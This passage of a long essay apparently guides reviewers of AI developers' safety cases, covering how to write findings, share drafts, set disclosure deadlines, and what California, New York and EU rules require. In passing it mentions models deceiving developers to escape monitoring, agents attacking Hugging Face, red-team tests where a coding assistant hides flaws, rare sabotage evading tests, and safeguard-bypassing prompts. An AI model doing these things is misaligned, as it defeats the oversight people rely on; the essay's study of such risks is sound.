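| Fault | What is wrong with the evidence or the inference | The lowest possible answer covered every chance below 50 per cent |
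| Effect on the conclusion | A severity rating, and what readers can still believe | Significant: the survey cannot establish a very low risk, though other evidence supports one |
| Confidence | How sure the reviewer is, and why | High: the wording of the answers is enough to show the fault |
| What would resolve it | Evidence or a change that would make the reviewer withdraw the finding | An option for chances below 1 per cent, or a free choice of percentage |

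Quoting the exact claim protects the developer from criticism of something it never said. Stating the evidence shows that the reviewer has read it and lets readers judge whether the fault is real.

It is easy to confuse how confident a reviewer is in a finding with how serious the fault would be, but a reviewer can be certain about a trivial fault and unsure about a disastrous one. METR handled this well. It described pressure on the five employees as possible but said it had no reason to think that strong pressure had occurred.

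The last part is the hardest to write honestly, because the reviewer must be prepared to accept the evidence if the developer provides it. METR suggested adding the answer "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". This would fix the coarse answers but not resolve METR's doubt that employees can make such judgements accurately. A developer that ran a new survey with the extra option might feel cheated if METR then repeated the second objection. Reviewers should say which fault each remedy would fix and which would remain. METR's other proposals, such as tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, would depend less on employees' opinions.

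Some faults have no known remedy. The reviewer can then say so and suggest a weaker claim that the existing evidence would support.

#### Rewriting an accusation

Suppose a reviewer of Heron, the invented coding assistant, has written this:

> The company rigged its test to get a perfect score. Its safety case is a whitewash that no serious engineer would believe.

The reviewer may have noticed a real problem, but the company cannot tell what it is. The accusation is also about motive, for which the reviewer has no evidence. A better version would be:

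- **Exact claim:** "Reviewers catch harmful changes, even disguised ones."
- **Evidence offered:** Staff told Heron to hide flaws in 60 changes, and reviewers caught all 60.
- **Fault:** The reviewers knew that flaws were coming and read with unusual care. The company has not tested them on an ordinary day.
- **Effect on the conclusion:** Critical to the company's argument, which depends on everyday review. The test does not show that reviewers miss flaws in everyday work.
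- **Confidence:** High that the reviewers had been warned, because the company confirmed it in writing. Moderate that the warning made much difference.
- **What would resolve it:** A trial in which reviewers do not know which changes contain planted flaws or when the trial is taking place, with a safeguard that stops those changes going live. If they caught all of 300 flaws, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in 100.

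The new version is much more polite but also harder for the company to dismiss. An engineer could answer the old version just by denying having rigged the test. To answer the new one, the company has to run another trial, explain why the warning did not matter, or make a weaker claim.

The company can also show that the reviewer is wrong. If it had already run a surprise trial and forgotten to mention it, it could send the results. It could not answer the original accusation this way, because nobody can prove that an argument is not a whitewash.

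In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's decision to rely on the staff survey with one word, "Yikes." He had noticed the same weakness as METR, and he fairly added that every other company's system was worse. Such a short warning can alert readers quickly, but Anthropic could not have learned from it that the survey needed more answer options. Mowshowitz was commenting on a public document, whereas METR had seen the survey questions, and reviewers with that access have less excuse for being vague.

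### Publishing the evidence behind a review

A well-written finding can still be wrong, and readers can check it only if they can see the evidence. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argued in September 2026 for publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a review's conclusions, which she calls evidence transparency. She thinks the most urgent need is for more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

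She gives three reasons to publish it. AI companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which they struggle to do privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less from fast progress, could take part in setting standards. Outsiders could also check the reviewers' work, because nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if reviewers publish only a verdict.

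In its review of the survey, METR quoted the lowest answer option, so readers can check that that option covers every chance below 50 per cent. They can also find the first 16 answers in Anthropic's system card. But they have to trust METR's account of how Anthropic spoke to the five employees, and its judgement of how reassuring the private evidence about the model's mistakes was.

Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible because reviewers have limited time and developers redact trade secrets. METR's Hugging Face report included an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Readers of such a report would still have to trust that the reviewers were not lying, but would depend less on the reviewers' scientific judgement. She believes a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can.

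That may be too optimistic, because the prompts the investigators gave the AI model reading the transcripts could have affected what it found. Someone without those prompts can check the quoted examples but can't easily learn what the model missed. Cotra also has a stake in the argument, since it would favour evaluators that work the way METR tries to. But her proposal would also help outsiders find METR's mistakes, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for her argument.

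Reviewers may also have to keep some evidence secret to get access to it. A developer might show them its monitoring system only if they don't publish the details, and publishing those details could help a misaligned model evade the system. Reviewers can at least say how much the unpublished evidence mattered, as METR did in a short statement at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Reviewers can also publish the criticisms they withdrew. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR labelled some points as resolved by private correspondence instead of deleting them. Readers could see which doubts Anthropic had answered, though not always how. If several reviewers withdraw similar criticisms of the same developer after private explanations, the developer should probably include its explanation in the next public report.

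### Whether tone matters

Many reviewers believe that developers respond better to courteous criticism, and research on feedback gives this belief some support. The research does not show that praise makes criticism work better.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who received it did better than about two-thirds of those who did not. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain why some interventions helped and others hurt.

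Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), proposed that feedback works better when it makes people think about the task and worse when it makes them think about themselves. Someone who feels insulted may put their effort into defending their reputation, and someone who feels flattered may also stop thinking about the work. Feedback that contained praise or destructive criticism helped less than feedback with neither. Feedback also helped less with complex tasks, and safety cases are complex.

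They advise combining feedback with clear goals that people have already set. For a review, this supports agreeing on the standard before the work begins, telling the developer what would resolve each finding, and replacing "the company rigged its test" with a description of the test. This is an inference from the studies' general pattern, since they did not compare these ways of reviewing a safety case.

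Negative feedback can also affect motivation differently from performance. A researcher could improve a safety case after a harsh review and still decide never to write another. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* (Fong, 2014) describes a prominent view that negative feedback generally harms motivation, and competing views that it may sometimes do no harm or even help.

The effects of hostile peer review on scientists may not carry over to companies that write safety cases, although peer review seems a closer comparison because reviewers also criticize a technical argument. When scientists report that a hostile review hurt their confidence or delayed their work, they are describing its effect on individuals. Scientists also usually want to publish again because their careers depend on it, whereas a company can decide that its safety case has brought it nothing but trouble and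 not produce another.

All this research is therefore limited by its focus on individuals. A company's decision to disclose may depend on lawyers, executives and competitors who never read the review closely enough to notice its tone. Tone could still affect the decision indirectly, through the employees who wrote the safety case. Employees who think the review was fair may argue for publishing the next case and inviting the same reviewers, while those who feel humiliated may side with a lawyer who wants to publish less. This is plausible, but the feedback studies do not show how often these employees would change the company's decision.

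The research gives reviewers enough reason to avoid insults, which add no evidence and may distract people from the fault, but no reason to soften a verdict.

### Criticising organisations and giving useful praise

Reviewers can keep attention on the work by criticising the organisation's claims instead of its staff. The finding "Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no" doesn't need to name the employee who compiled the table, because Anthropic approved the report and can correct it. Reviewers should be especially careful not to expose survey respondents. With only 16 of them, colleagues could identify the person who never answered the question from a job title or an unusual quotation. Employees who expect to be identified may give more guarded answers next time, which would make the evidence worse.

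Sometimes a reviewer needs to mention a role. According to the system card, the survey was mainly meant to inform Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to determine whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold. If that officer had received only the final result and not the five original answers, this would be a fault in the company's decision process, and the reviewer could describe it without speculating about the officer's competence or motives.

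Praise is useful if it tells the developer what to keep. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for releasing evaluations openly, a practice other developers can copy. Those developers learn little from being told that a company "takes safety seriously", which a reviewer usually cannot verify.

Anthropic deserves similar praise for publishing the first answers to its survey. It disclosed in the system card that five of 16 employees had initially disagreed with the company's conclusion. Outsiders reading only the risk report would have seen "none". Critics who quote the five answers should acknowledge that Anthropic volunteered them. METR also gave specific praise that the public had no other way to get. It said that the report's summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's monitoring were generally consistent with what it had seen in private.

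Praise should never replace the verdict. METR's criticism of the survey could have been written like this:

> The staff survey is a welcome addition to the evidence. Anthropic may wish to consider offering a wider range of answers in future.

Both sentences are defensible, but readers wouldn't learn from them that the survey could not support the report's conclusion. METR avoided this problem in its summary. It first said plainly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and only later said that METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons.

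Reviewers can avoid being too gentle or too vague by setting severity ratings before they write the prose, and by asking someone who has not read the review to read only its summary. That person should be able to say which fault is worst and whether the safety case is good enough for the decision it supports. When a fault is critical and the model is already in use, the reviewer should use the first sentence to tell the company what to stop doing. For Heron, that sentence might be "The company should stop using Heron's code in emergency fixes until an engineer reviews every one." The reviewer can thank the company for its cooperation later in the review.

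## Sharing drafts, publishing and checking the response

Reviewers often send the developer a draft before they publish. The developer can then correct factual mistakes, point out details that would help an attacker, and write a reply that readers see alongside the criticism.

Corrections can improve both the critique and the safety report. For its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. The report said only that the test did not bring out the model's full ability, so METR asked for the score in a minor draft finding. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, and METR withdrew the finding. Anthropic then added information to its report, so the public benefited too.

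Sharing a draft also has drawbacks. It delays the review, perhaps while people are already using the model. The developer may press for gentler wording, and a reviewer who hopes for another invitation may agree to it. The developer's press office could also use the time to announce the favourable findings early, or to give journalists a rebuttal before they can read the criticism. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking the developer to agree, before it sees the draft, that neither side will discuss it publicly until a set date.

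### Whether critics owe a warning

Members of the effective altruism movement often criticise one another's organisations online, and they disagree about whether critics should share drafts first. In *Run Posts By Orgs*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued that they generally should. Outsiders often lack important details, and an organisation that gets no warning must either drop everything to reply at once or reply later, when most people who read the criticism will never see the answer.

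Kaufman suggests giving about a week's notice, or a little longer if a key person is away. He says critics have no duty to change anything and can refuse repeated requests for more time. He exempts urgent criticism and critics who fear retaliation. He also admits his rule would prevent some good posts, because some people lose the motivation to write if they can't publish straight away.

Some readers thought this drawback was larger than he acknowledged. In the comments on *Run Posts By Orgs*, a staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, said nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticising it. The commenter argued that people can trust an organisation's good reputation only if they would expect to have heard any bad news. The commenter added that frightened critics may be afraid to admit their fear, which makes an exemption for them hard to use.

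The blogger dynomight, in *Arguing without warning*, goes further and suggests that critics should sometimes give no notice, even to friends, so that nobody comes to expect it. The post argues that careful criticism is scarce and brings little recognition, so people should make it easier. Settling a doubt in private can also leave the public worse informed, since other readers may share the doubt but never see the answer, or may find the answer unconvincing. The statistician Andrew Gelman usually doesn't contact authors first either. Gelman (2017) finds that they dislike admitting errors, and points out that published work is public.

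The case against warning a company before publishing criticism is strongest when the criticism is about what a document contains. Anyone can check whether DeepMind's scheming paper defines "severe harm", and an unpublished definition does not help readers. The case is much weaker for claims about what a company did. Only DeepMind knows whether it carried out a hazard analysis, so a reviewer who wants to write that it didn't should ask first. A short comment on published text needs no warning, but after a review that has taken months, it is worth waiting another week to catch mistakes.

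Kaufman meant his rule for a community with shared goals, and told a commenter that he would not apply it to criticism from outside. Accuracy is a better reason to share a draft with a large AI developer than sparing its staff a stressful weekend. The developer has lawyers and a press office, so that courtesy matters less than it would for a small charity.

Sharing drafts can be quick. A forum user called Elizabeth, who had been wary of the practice, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organisations. Ten of the 14 contacts had replied by the start of the next day. But none had more than a few paragraphs to check, and a developer will need longer to answer a full review.

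### METR's timetable

METR sent Anthropic its criticisms in stages when it reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 risk report. An appendix by METR gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares non-public material and the review begins | 0 |
| 25 March | METR sends an itemised list of disagreements | 19 |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of the review | 39 |
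| 27 April | METR sends two final versions | 52 |
| 8 May | METR publishes both | 63 |

Other reviewers could easily adopt the itemised list. It lets a developer correct the facts before anyone argues about wording, and before the reviewer spends days on a passage that one email could disprove. Anthropic received the list 33 days before it received the final versions.

The process took nine weeks, a long time in this industry. Anthropic had published the system card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, so METR had to tell readers that its review did not apply to that model. METR's previous review, of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, took 29 days, and METR updated that review a day after receiving Anthropic's revised report.

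A small team working only from public documents could move even faster. It might send the developer factual questions as they come up, share a draft two weeks before publication, allow one week for a reply and keep the other for corrections.

### Why METR published two versions

One of the two versions that METR sent on 27 April covers the risk report as it stood that day. The other assumes that Anthropic would correct the miscounted survey answer and add the missing word "modest", so it leaves out one significant fault and one minor fault. METR recommends that readers use the original.

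If METR had published only the original, Anthropic would have had less reason to correct its report quickly, because the review would not have shown the correction. Publishing only the updated version would have removed the miscounted answer from the review, and developers could then publish careless reports and rely on reviewers to fix them before anyone noticed. With both versions, readers can see the mistake and the expected correction. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR (2025) and Anthropic each revised their documents several times during the exchange, and METR published a single review at the end.

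A weakness of the updated May review is that METR credits Anthropic with corrections it only expected Anthropic to make. For its two March reviews, METR had at least read a revised report. In May it promised another review if the public report changed in ways that affected its opinion, but it did not promise to tell readers if the expected corrections never appeared. A reviewer who uses this format should set a date to check for the changes and withdraw the credit if the developer has not made them by then.

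Writing two full reviews is also a lot of work, so a small team could publish one review, mark each relevant finding "corrected after the reviewers raised it", and keep the original wording visible.

### Deadlines for repairing software flaws

Security researchers have a similar problem when they find a flaw in a company's software. If they keep it private, the company may never repair it, but if they publish at once, attackers can use it. In 2000 the researcher Jeff Forristal drafted a compromise called RFPolicy. According to Dark Reading, the policy called for researchers to give the company a chance to repair the flaw, but let them publish alone if the company stopped sending updates or took unreasonably long.

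Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, replaced "unreasonably long" with a 90-day deadline for companies to release a repair (Project Zero, 2019). If a company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the repair comes out. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though a company can have 14 more days if it commits to releasing a repair in that time.

For over a decade, Google's researchers had let companies choose the date. Many repairs took more than six months and some never came. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws. Companies repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a repair. One company responded 40 per cent faster over seven years. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers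 and passes them to the companies responsible, also reports in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that cutting its deadline from 180 to 120 days helped reduce repair times.

Deadlines probably speed up repairs, but this evidence comes from the organisations that set them and mostly compares one period with another. Companies might have become faster anyway. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, warned that changes in what the team chose to study could affect its figures as much as changes in companies' behaviour. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies prioritise its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the gain may come from delaying other repairs.

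Speed can also reduce quality. Microsoft argued that faster is not always better, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The Zero Day Initiative later complained that repairs were getting worse and set separate deadlines for flaws left by faulty repairs. Deadlines may not have caused the decline, but a developer rushing to rewrite a safety case could easily change the wording without improving the evidence.

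### Which faults can wait

Security researchers wait to publish mainly because the details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. Most faults in a safety case, such as too few answer options in Anthropic's staff survey, are of no use to an attacker. The reviewer therefore needs to wait only long enough for the developer to check the facts and write a reply. If the developer wants to run a better test, the results can go into an update.

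Some findings do contain dangerous details, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a blind spot in the system that monitors it. The reviewer can report that the safeguard fails and hold back the method. Willis (2025) announced a similar trial at Project Zero, in which the team would name the company, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but give no technical details. A reviewer of Heron, the invented coding assistant, could report at once that some changes go live without review, and wait for the company to close the emergency route before explaining how to trigger it.

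| Fault in the safety case | How long to wait | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined term, a wrong number or an overstated claim | One or two weeks, for a reply | Everything |
| Missing or weak evidence | One or two weeks, for a reply | Everything, and any new test the developer has promised |
| A method for getting past a safeguard | No wait for the fact, but hold back the method until the developer has repaired the weakness | That the safeguard fails, and how much this matters |
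| A fault that is putting people in danger now | Hours or days | A warning that users can act on, without details that help attackers |

Publishing an attack method on a fixed deadline would be riskier for AI than for most software. Project Zero argues that disclosing unrepaired flaws helps attackers little, because each disclosure usually reveals only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill. But a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it, and the developer may not know how to fix the weakness within 90 days. If the developer misses a deadline, the reviewer should publish that fact and keep the prompt private.

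Danger to users is a reason to publish sooner. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero cuts its deadline from 90 days to seven, with a possible three-day extension. *Disclosure Timing*, guidance from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, supports publishing early if a company ignores the report, denies the flaw or acts in bad faith, but lists severe impact as a reason to delay. For a safety case, severe impact is usually a reason to publish sooner, because customers can protect themselves without waiting for a repair. For example, the payment service could stop using Heron the same afternoon.

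### Publishing the review

The summary should give the reviewer's agreement and disagreement together. METR ended its May summary by saying, in one sentence, that it agreed the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic's supporters and critics would each have to cut that sentence to quote only the part they liked.

Careful wording does not always prevent others from exaggerating a critique. In its March review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low and called the misbehaviour it had noted "low-severity". A small website covered the review under the headline *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* (2026). METR did have two major disagreements with Anthropic, but they concerned the strength of the evidence and reasoning.

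METR's titles, which begin "Review of", are hard to misread, but they don't state the verdict, so other people have to write the headline. A title can state the verdict if it makes clear that the fault is in the argument. "Heron fails safety review" suggests that Heron is dangerous. "Heron's safety case does not show that reviewers catch disguised flaws" is clumsier but accurate, and a journalist could use it unchanged.

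Before publication, a colleague can read the summary's most damaging and most flattering sentences on their own. If either is misleading out of context, it needs its qualification in the same sentence. Reviewers should also prepare a short answer to the obvious question of whether the model is dangerous. If an article gets that answer wrong, they should ask for a correction, even if the exaggeration is bringing their review more readers.

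The developer's reply should appear with the review, in the developer's own words. Anthropic did this well for the 2025 pilot. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews, noted some disagreements and listed possible improvements in an appendix. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus. Reviewers can do the same, since readers can cope with an open disagreement if they can see both sides.

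### Keeping a public list of findings

A promise to fix something is easy to forget once press coverage ends. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page deals with this by listing each reported flaw with its deadline, the date of any repair and the number of days it took, with overdue flaws in a separate table. On 3 November 2026 that table had six entries, and five of them concerned Android software or Pixel phones from Google, which employs the Project Zero team. Publishing its own employer's overdue flaws makes the team more believable when it criticises other companies.

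The page also records when the first known user's device was protected. For most repaired flaws, this date is unknown. Reviewers of safety cases need a similar distinction between what the developer says it changed and what somebody has checked. A list for Heron might look like this three months after the review:

| Finding | Company's reply | Change made | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can put Heron's fixes live without review during an outage | Agrees | New rule that an engineer must review every fix | No, the company has not shared logs from recent outages |
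| Human reviewers knew that flaws were coming | Agrees, but doubts that it mattered | Surprise trial planned for March | Not yet due |
| "Harmful change" has no definition | Agrees | Definition added to the safety case | Yes, the reviewers read it and closed the finding |
| Two harmless changes may do damage together | Disagrees, because engineers test the whole system every night | None | Yes, the reviewers saw the test results and lowered the rating to minor |

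A developer's refusal to change something should not automatically count against it, because the developer may have a good answer, as the last row shows. When a company declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with the status "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the company's response. Project Zero says companies have assessed its reports much more carefully since it began doing this.

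A list would also give developers credit for improvements that outsiders now miss, such as the unannounced fixes that the Belfer Center study could not count. Checking takes time that reviewers could spend on another safety case, so it may be enough to update the list after three months and again when the developer publishes its next report.

### When the developer does not answer

Some developers will ignore the draft. Dynomight once wrote several times to an education study's authors to ask for figures missing from their paper, and got no response. Two better-known writers then took up the criticism, and the authors didn't respond to them either.

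If the company does not reply, reviewers should check that the draft reached the right person, send one reminder and then publish on the date given in the first message. The review can record this: "The reviewers sent the company a draft on 3 March and a reminder on 10 March. They had received no reply by 17 March." Silence does not confirm the findings, because the company may be busy or its lawyers may have told staff not to comment during an investigation.

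If the company does not reply, a reviewer should turn any claim that only the company could confirm into an open question. The reviewer of Heron, for example, should write only that the safety case does not mention emergency fixes, not that nobody reviews them.

A confidentiality agreement may prevent a reviewer from publishing until the developer has checked the text. The agreement should therefore treat silence after a set number of days as consent, so that the developer cannot block a review by not replying. If the reviewer has found a fault that could endanger people and the developer does not respond, the reviewer can ask a neutral third party how to proceed, as CERT/CC suggests for difficult cases.

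A developer may also reply weeks after publication. The reviewer should then add the reply, with its date, at the top of the review, update the list of findings, and send the reply to any journalist who covered the original criticism.

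## Rules and formats that make disclosure depend less on goodwill

Even a careful reviewer can't assess what a developer chooses not to publish. California and the European Union now limit the largest developers' freedom to make that choice, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

A disclosure law can ban silence more easily than vagueness. In the payoff model, the developer already did better by publishing a vague document than by staying silent, so a ban on silence would not have changed what it published. Suppose a law requires the makers of Heron, the invented coding assistant, to publish a summary of their tests. They could write that reviewers who had been warned to expect flaws caught all 60, or that "internal testing found human review highly effective". Both sentences summarise the test, but outsiders can properly criticise only the first. The law's effect depends on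 how much detail it requires and who checks.

### What developers must publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By the time they release a new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in a system card.

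These rules address late and missing documents. OpenAI could justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card by saying that it was not a frontier model, but under SB 53 whether a model counts as one depends on the computing power used to train it. A fixed threshold may miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, so the law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

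A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it uses internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks, normally every three months. Anthropic therefore went beyond this part of the law when it publicly described the unreleased Model 2.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's SB 53, with a few stricter terms. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

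The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. For the most capable models, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a full framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so it is close to a safety case. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

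| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |
| For the public | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | The same, with a framework "in detail" | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| For officials only | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
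| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

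California's maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered by the main duties. A company might reasonably fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine. The European maximum rises with turnover, and is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. In both American states only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a reviewer who spots a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

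Both state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes outright lies riskier, but it would probably not cover "highly effective", which is too vague to be clearly false.

### How SB 53 is working

A company that breaks its own published framework also breaks SB 53, so promises that used to be voluntary now have legal force. In September 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but the watchdog could make the accusation because OpenAI had made a specific promise.

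Other companies may learn from this to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a lawyer might well advise replacing "we will publish an assessment of loss of control" with "we will consider publishing assessments where appropriate". The law would then have discouraged companies from making firm commitments rather than from reporting.

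The law also has gaps in what companies must report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these definitions.

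In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to avoid both regulating AI too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious risks. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed this approach before the law passed.

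Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" but think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. A year after the law passed, they still treated the level of detail in companies' frameworks as something California had yet to decide. Some of the people behind their guide have since joined organisations with a stake in that decision. The guide discloses that one writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

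SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. It requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that includes a promise of audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left room for federal legislation later.

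The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

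None of these commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or sets a deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive a damning report in June and keep it private without breaking any of them. It could also start answering questions about its safety evidence by saying that its auditor is satisfied, which would give the public less information than a published safety case.

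In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would go further than the accord by requiring companies to let outside evaluators into their development work.

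The accord would be much more useful to outsiders if each company published its auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the verdict and a list of unresolved faults. Publishing these would take little extra work once the audit was done, but it would restore the risk of embarrassment that makes some companies reluctant to disclose. That is presumably why a voluntary accord leaves it out.

### Whether trade secrets could hollow out the laws

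Shortly before SB 53 passed, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that companies might use the bill's trade secret exemption to avoid scrutiny. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and gains commercially from doing so. This can include training data, failed experiments, or the fact that a company is working on a particular ability.

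Even an honest trade-secret redaction can leave readers unable to judge the results of a safety test. If a developer invents a cheap and effective test that competitors could copy from a one-line description, it could lawfully black out the whole method. Companies can also stretch the exemption to cover information that is merely embarrassing. A court usually decides whether something is a trade secret only after somebody challenges the claim, so the redaction stands until then.

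Companies have a fair claim to some secrecy, as Hattingh accepts. A developer that had to give its best research to competitors would have less reason to do it. To limit abuse, both state laws allow a redaction only if it is necessary for one of the permitted purposes, and the company must describe and justify it as far as it can without revealing the secret. The company must also keep the unredacted original for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a case reaches court.

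These limits depend heavily on the company's own judgement. New York's draft would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework, but the redaction rule in the final law omits this, and California's has no such power either. Hattingh proposes two changes:

- Companies could not use trade secrecy to withhold facts that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.
- They would submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side.

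American rules on hazardous chemicals already allow the government to challenge claims of secrecy, and members of the public can ask it to do this.

States may find such changes harder to make later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government under a promise of secrecy, but not data it handed over after the law stopped promising secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists without an explicit promise of secrecy. AI companies that have relied on a broad exemption for ten years could argue that they also had come to expect secrecy. A state could still offer them something in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits, or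 pay them compensation.

Omission may be a larger loophole than trade secrecy. A company has to mark and justify a redaction, but it can leave an awkward result out of a summary without telling anyone. Heron's makers, for example, could simply not mention that their reviewers had been warned about the flaws. If a state narrowed the trade secrecy exemption and changed nothing else, companies might write shorter summaries, and reviewers would lose the visible redactions that now show them where to ask questions.

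Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing facts that every summary must include, such as the number of trials, the pass mark the company set in advance, and the strongest evidence against its conclusion. Few of these facts are valuable secrets. A regulator would have to keep updating the list, because the most informative tests change from year to year.

### Risk reports or safety cases

The format of a document can also affect how candid it is. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies should publish the evidence on both sides about risk, including incidents, broken commitments, questions they cannot answer and employees' views. Such a report would not have to estimate the risk.

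The main argument is that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias. The company probably won't stop if the argument fails, so its managers will want the best argument available, however weak. People writing a risk report can face the same pressure, but they have at least been asked to look for bad news. Heron's team might leave the emergency route out of a safety case because it doesn't support the claim, whereas the April outage would be an obvious item to include in a risk report.

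Redwood Research also sets out the opposing view, that the developer should have to prove safety before going ahead. Evidence about the most serious risks is likely to be limited, and companies can avoid looking for more. Under a safety case, limited evidence means that the developer has failed to justify the release. In a risk report, readers can take the same limited evidence to mean "no compelling evidence of danger" and conclude that the developer may continue.

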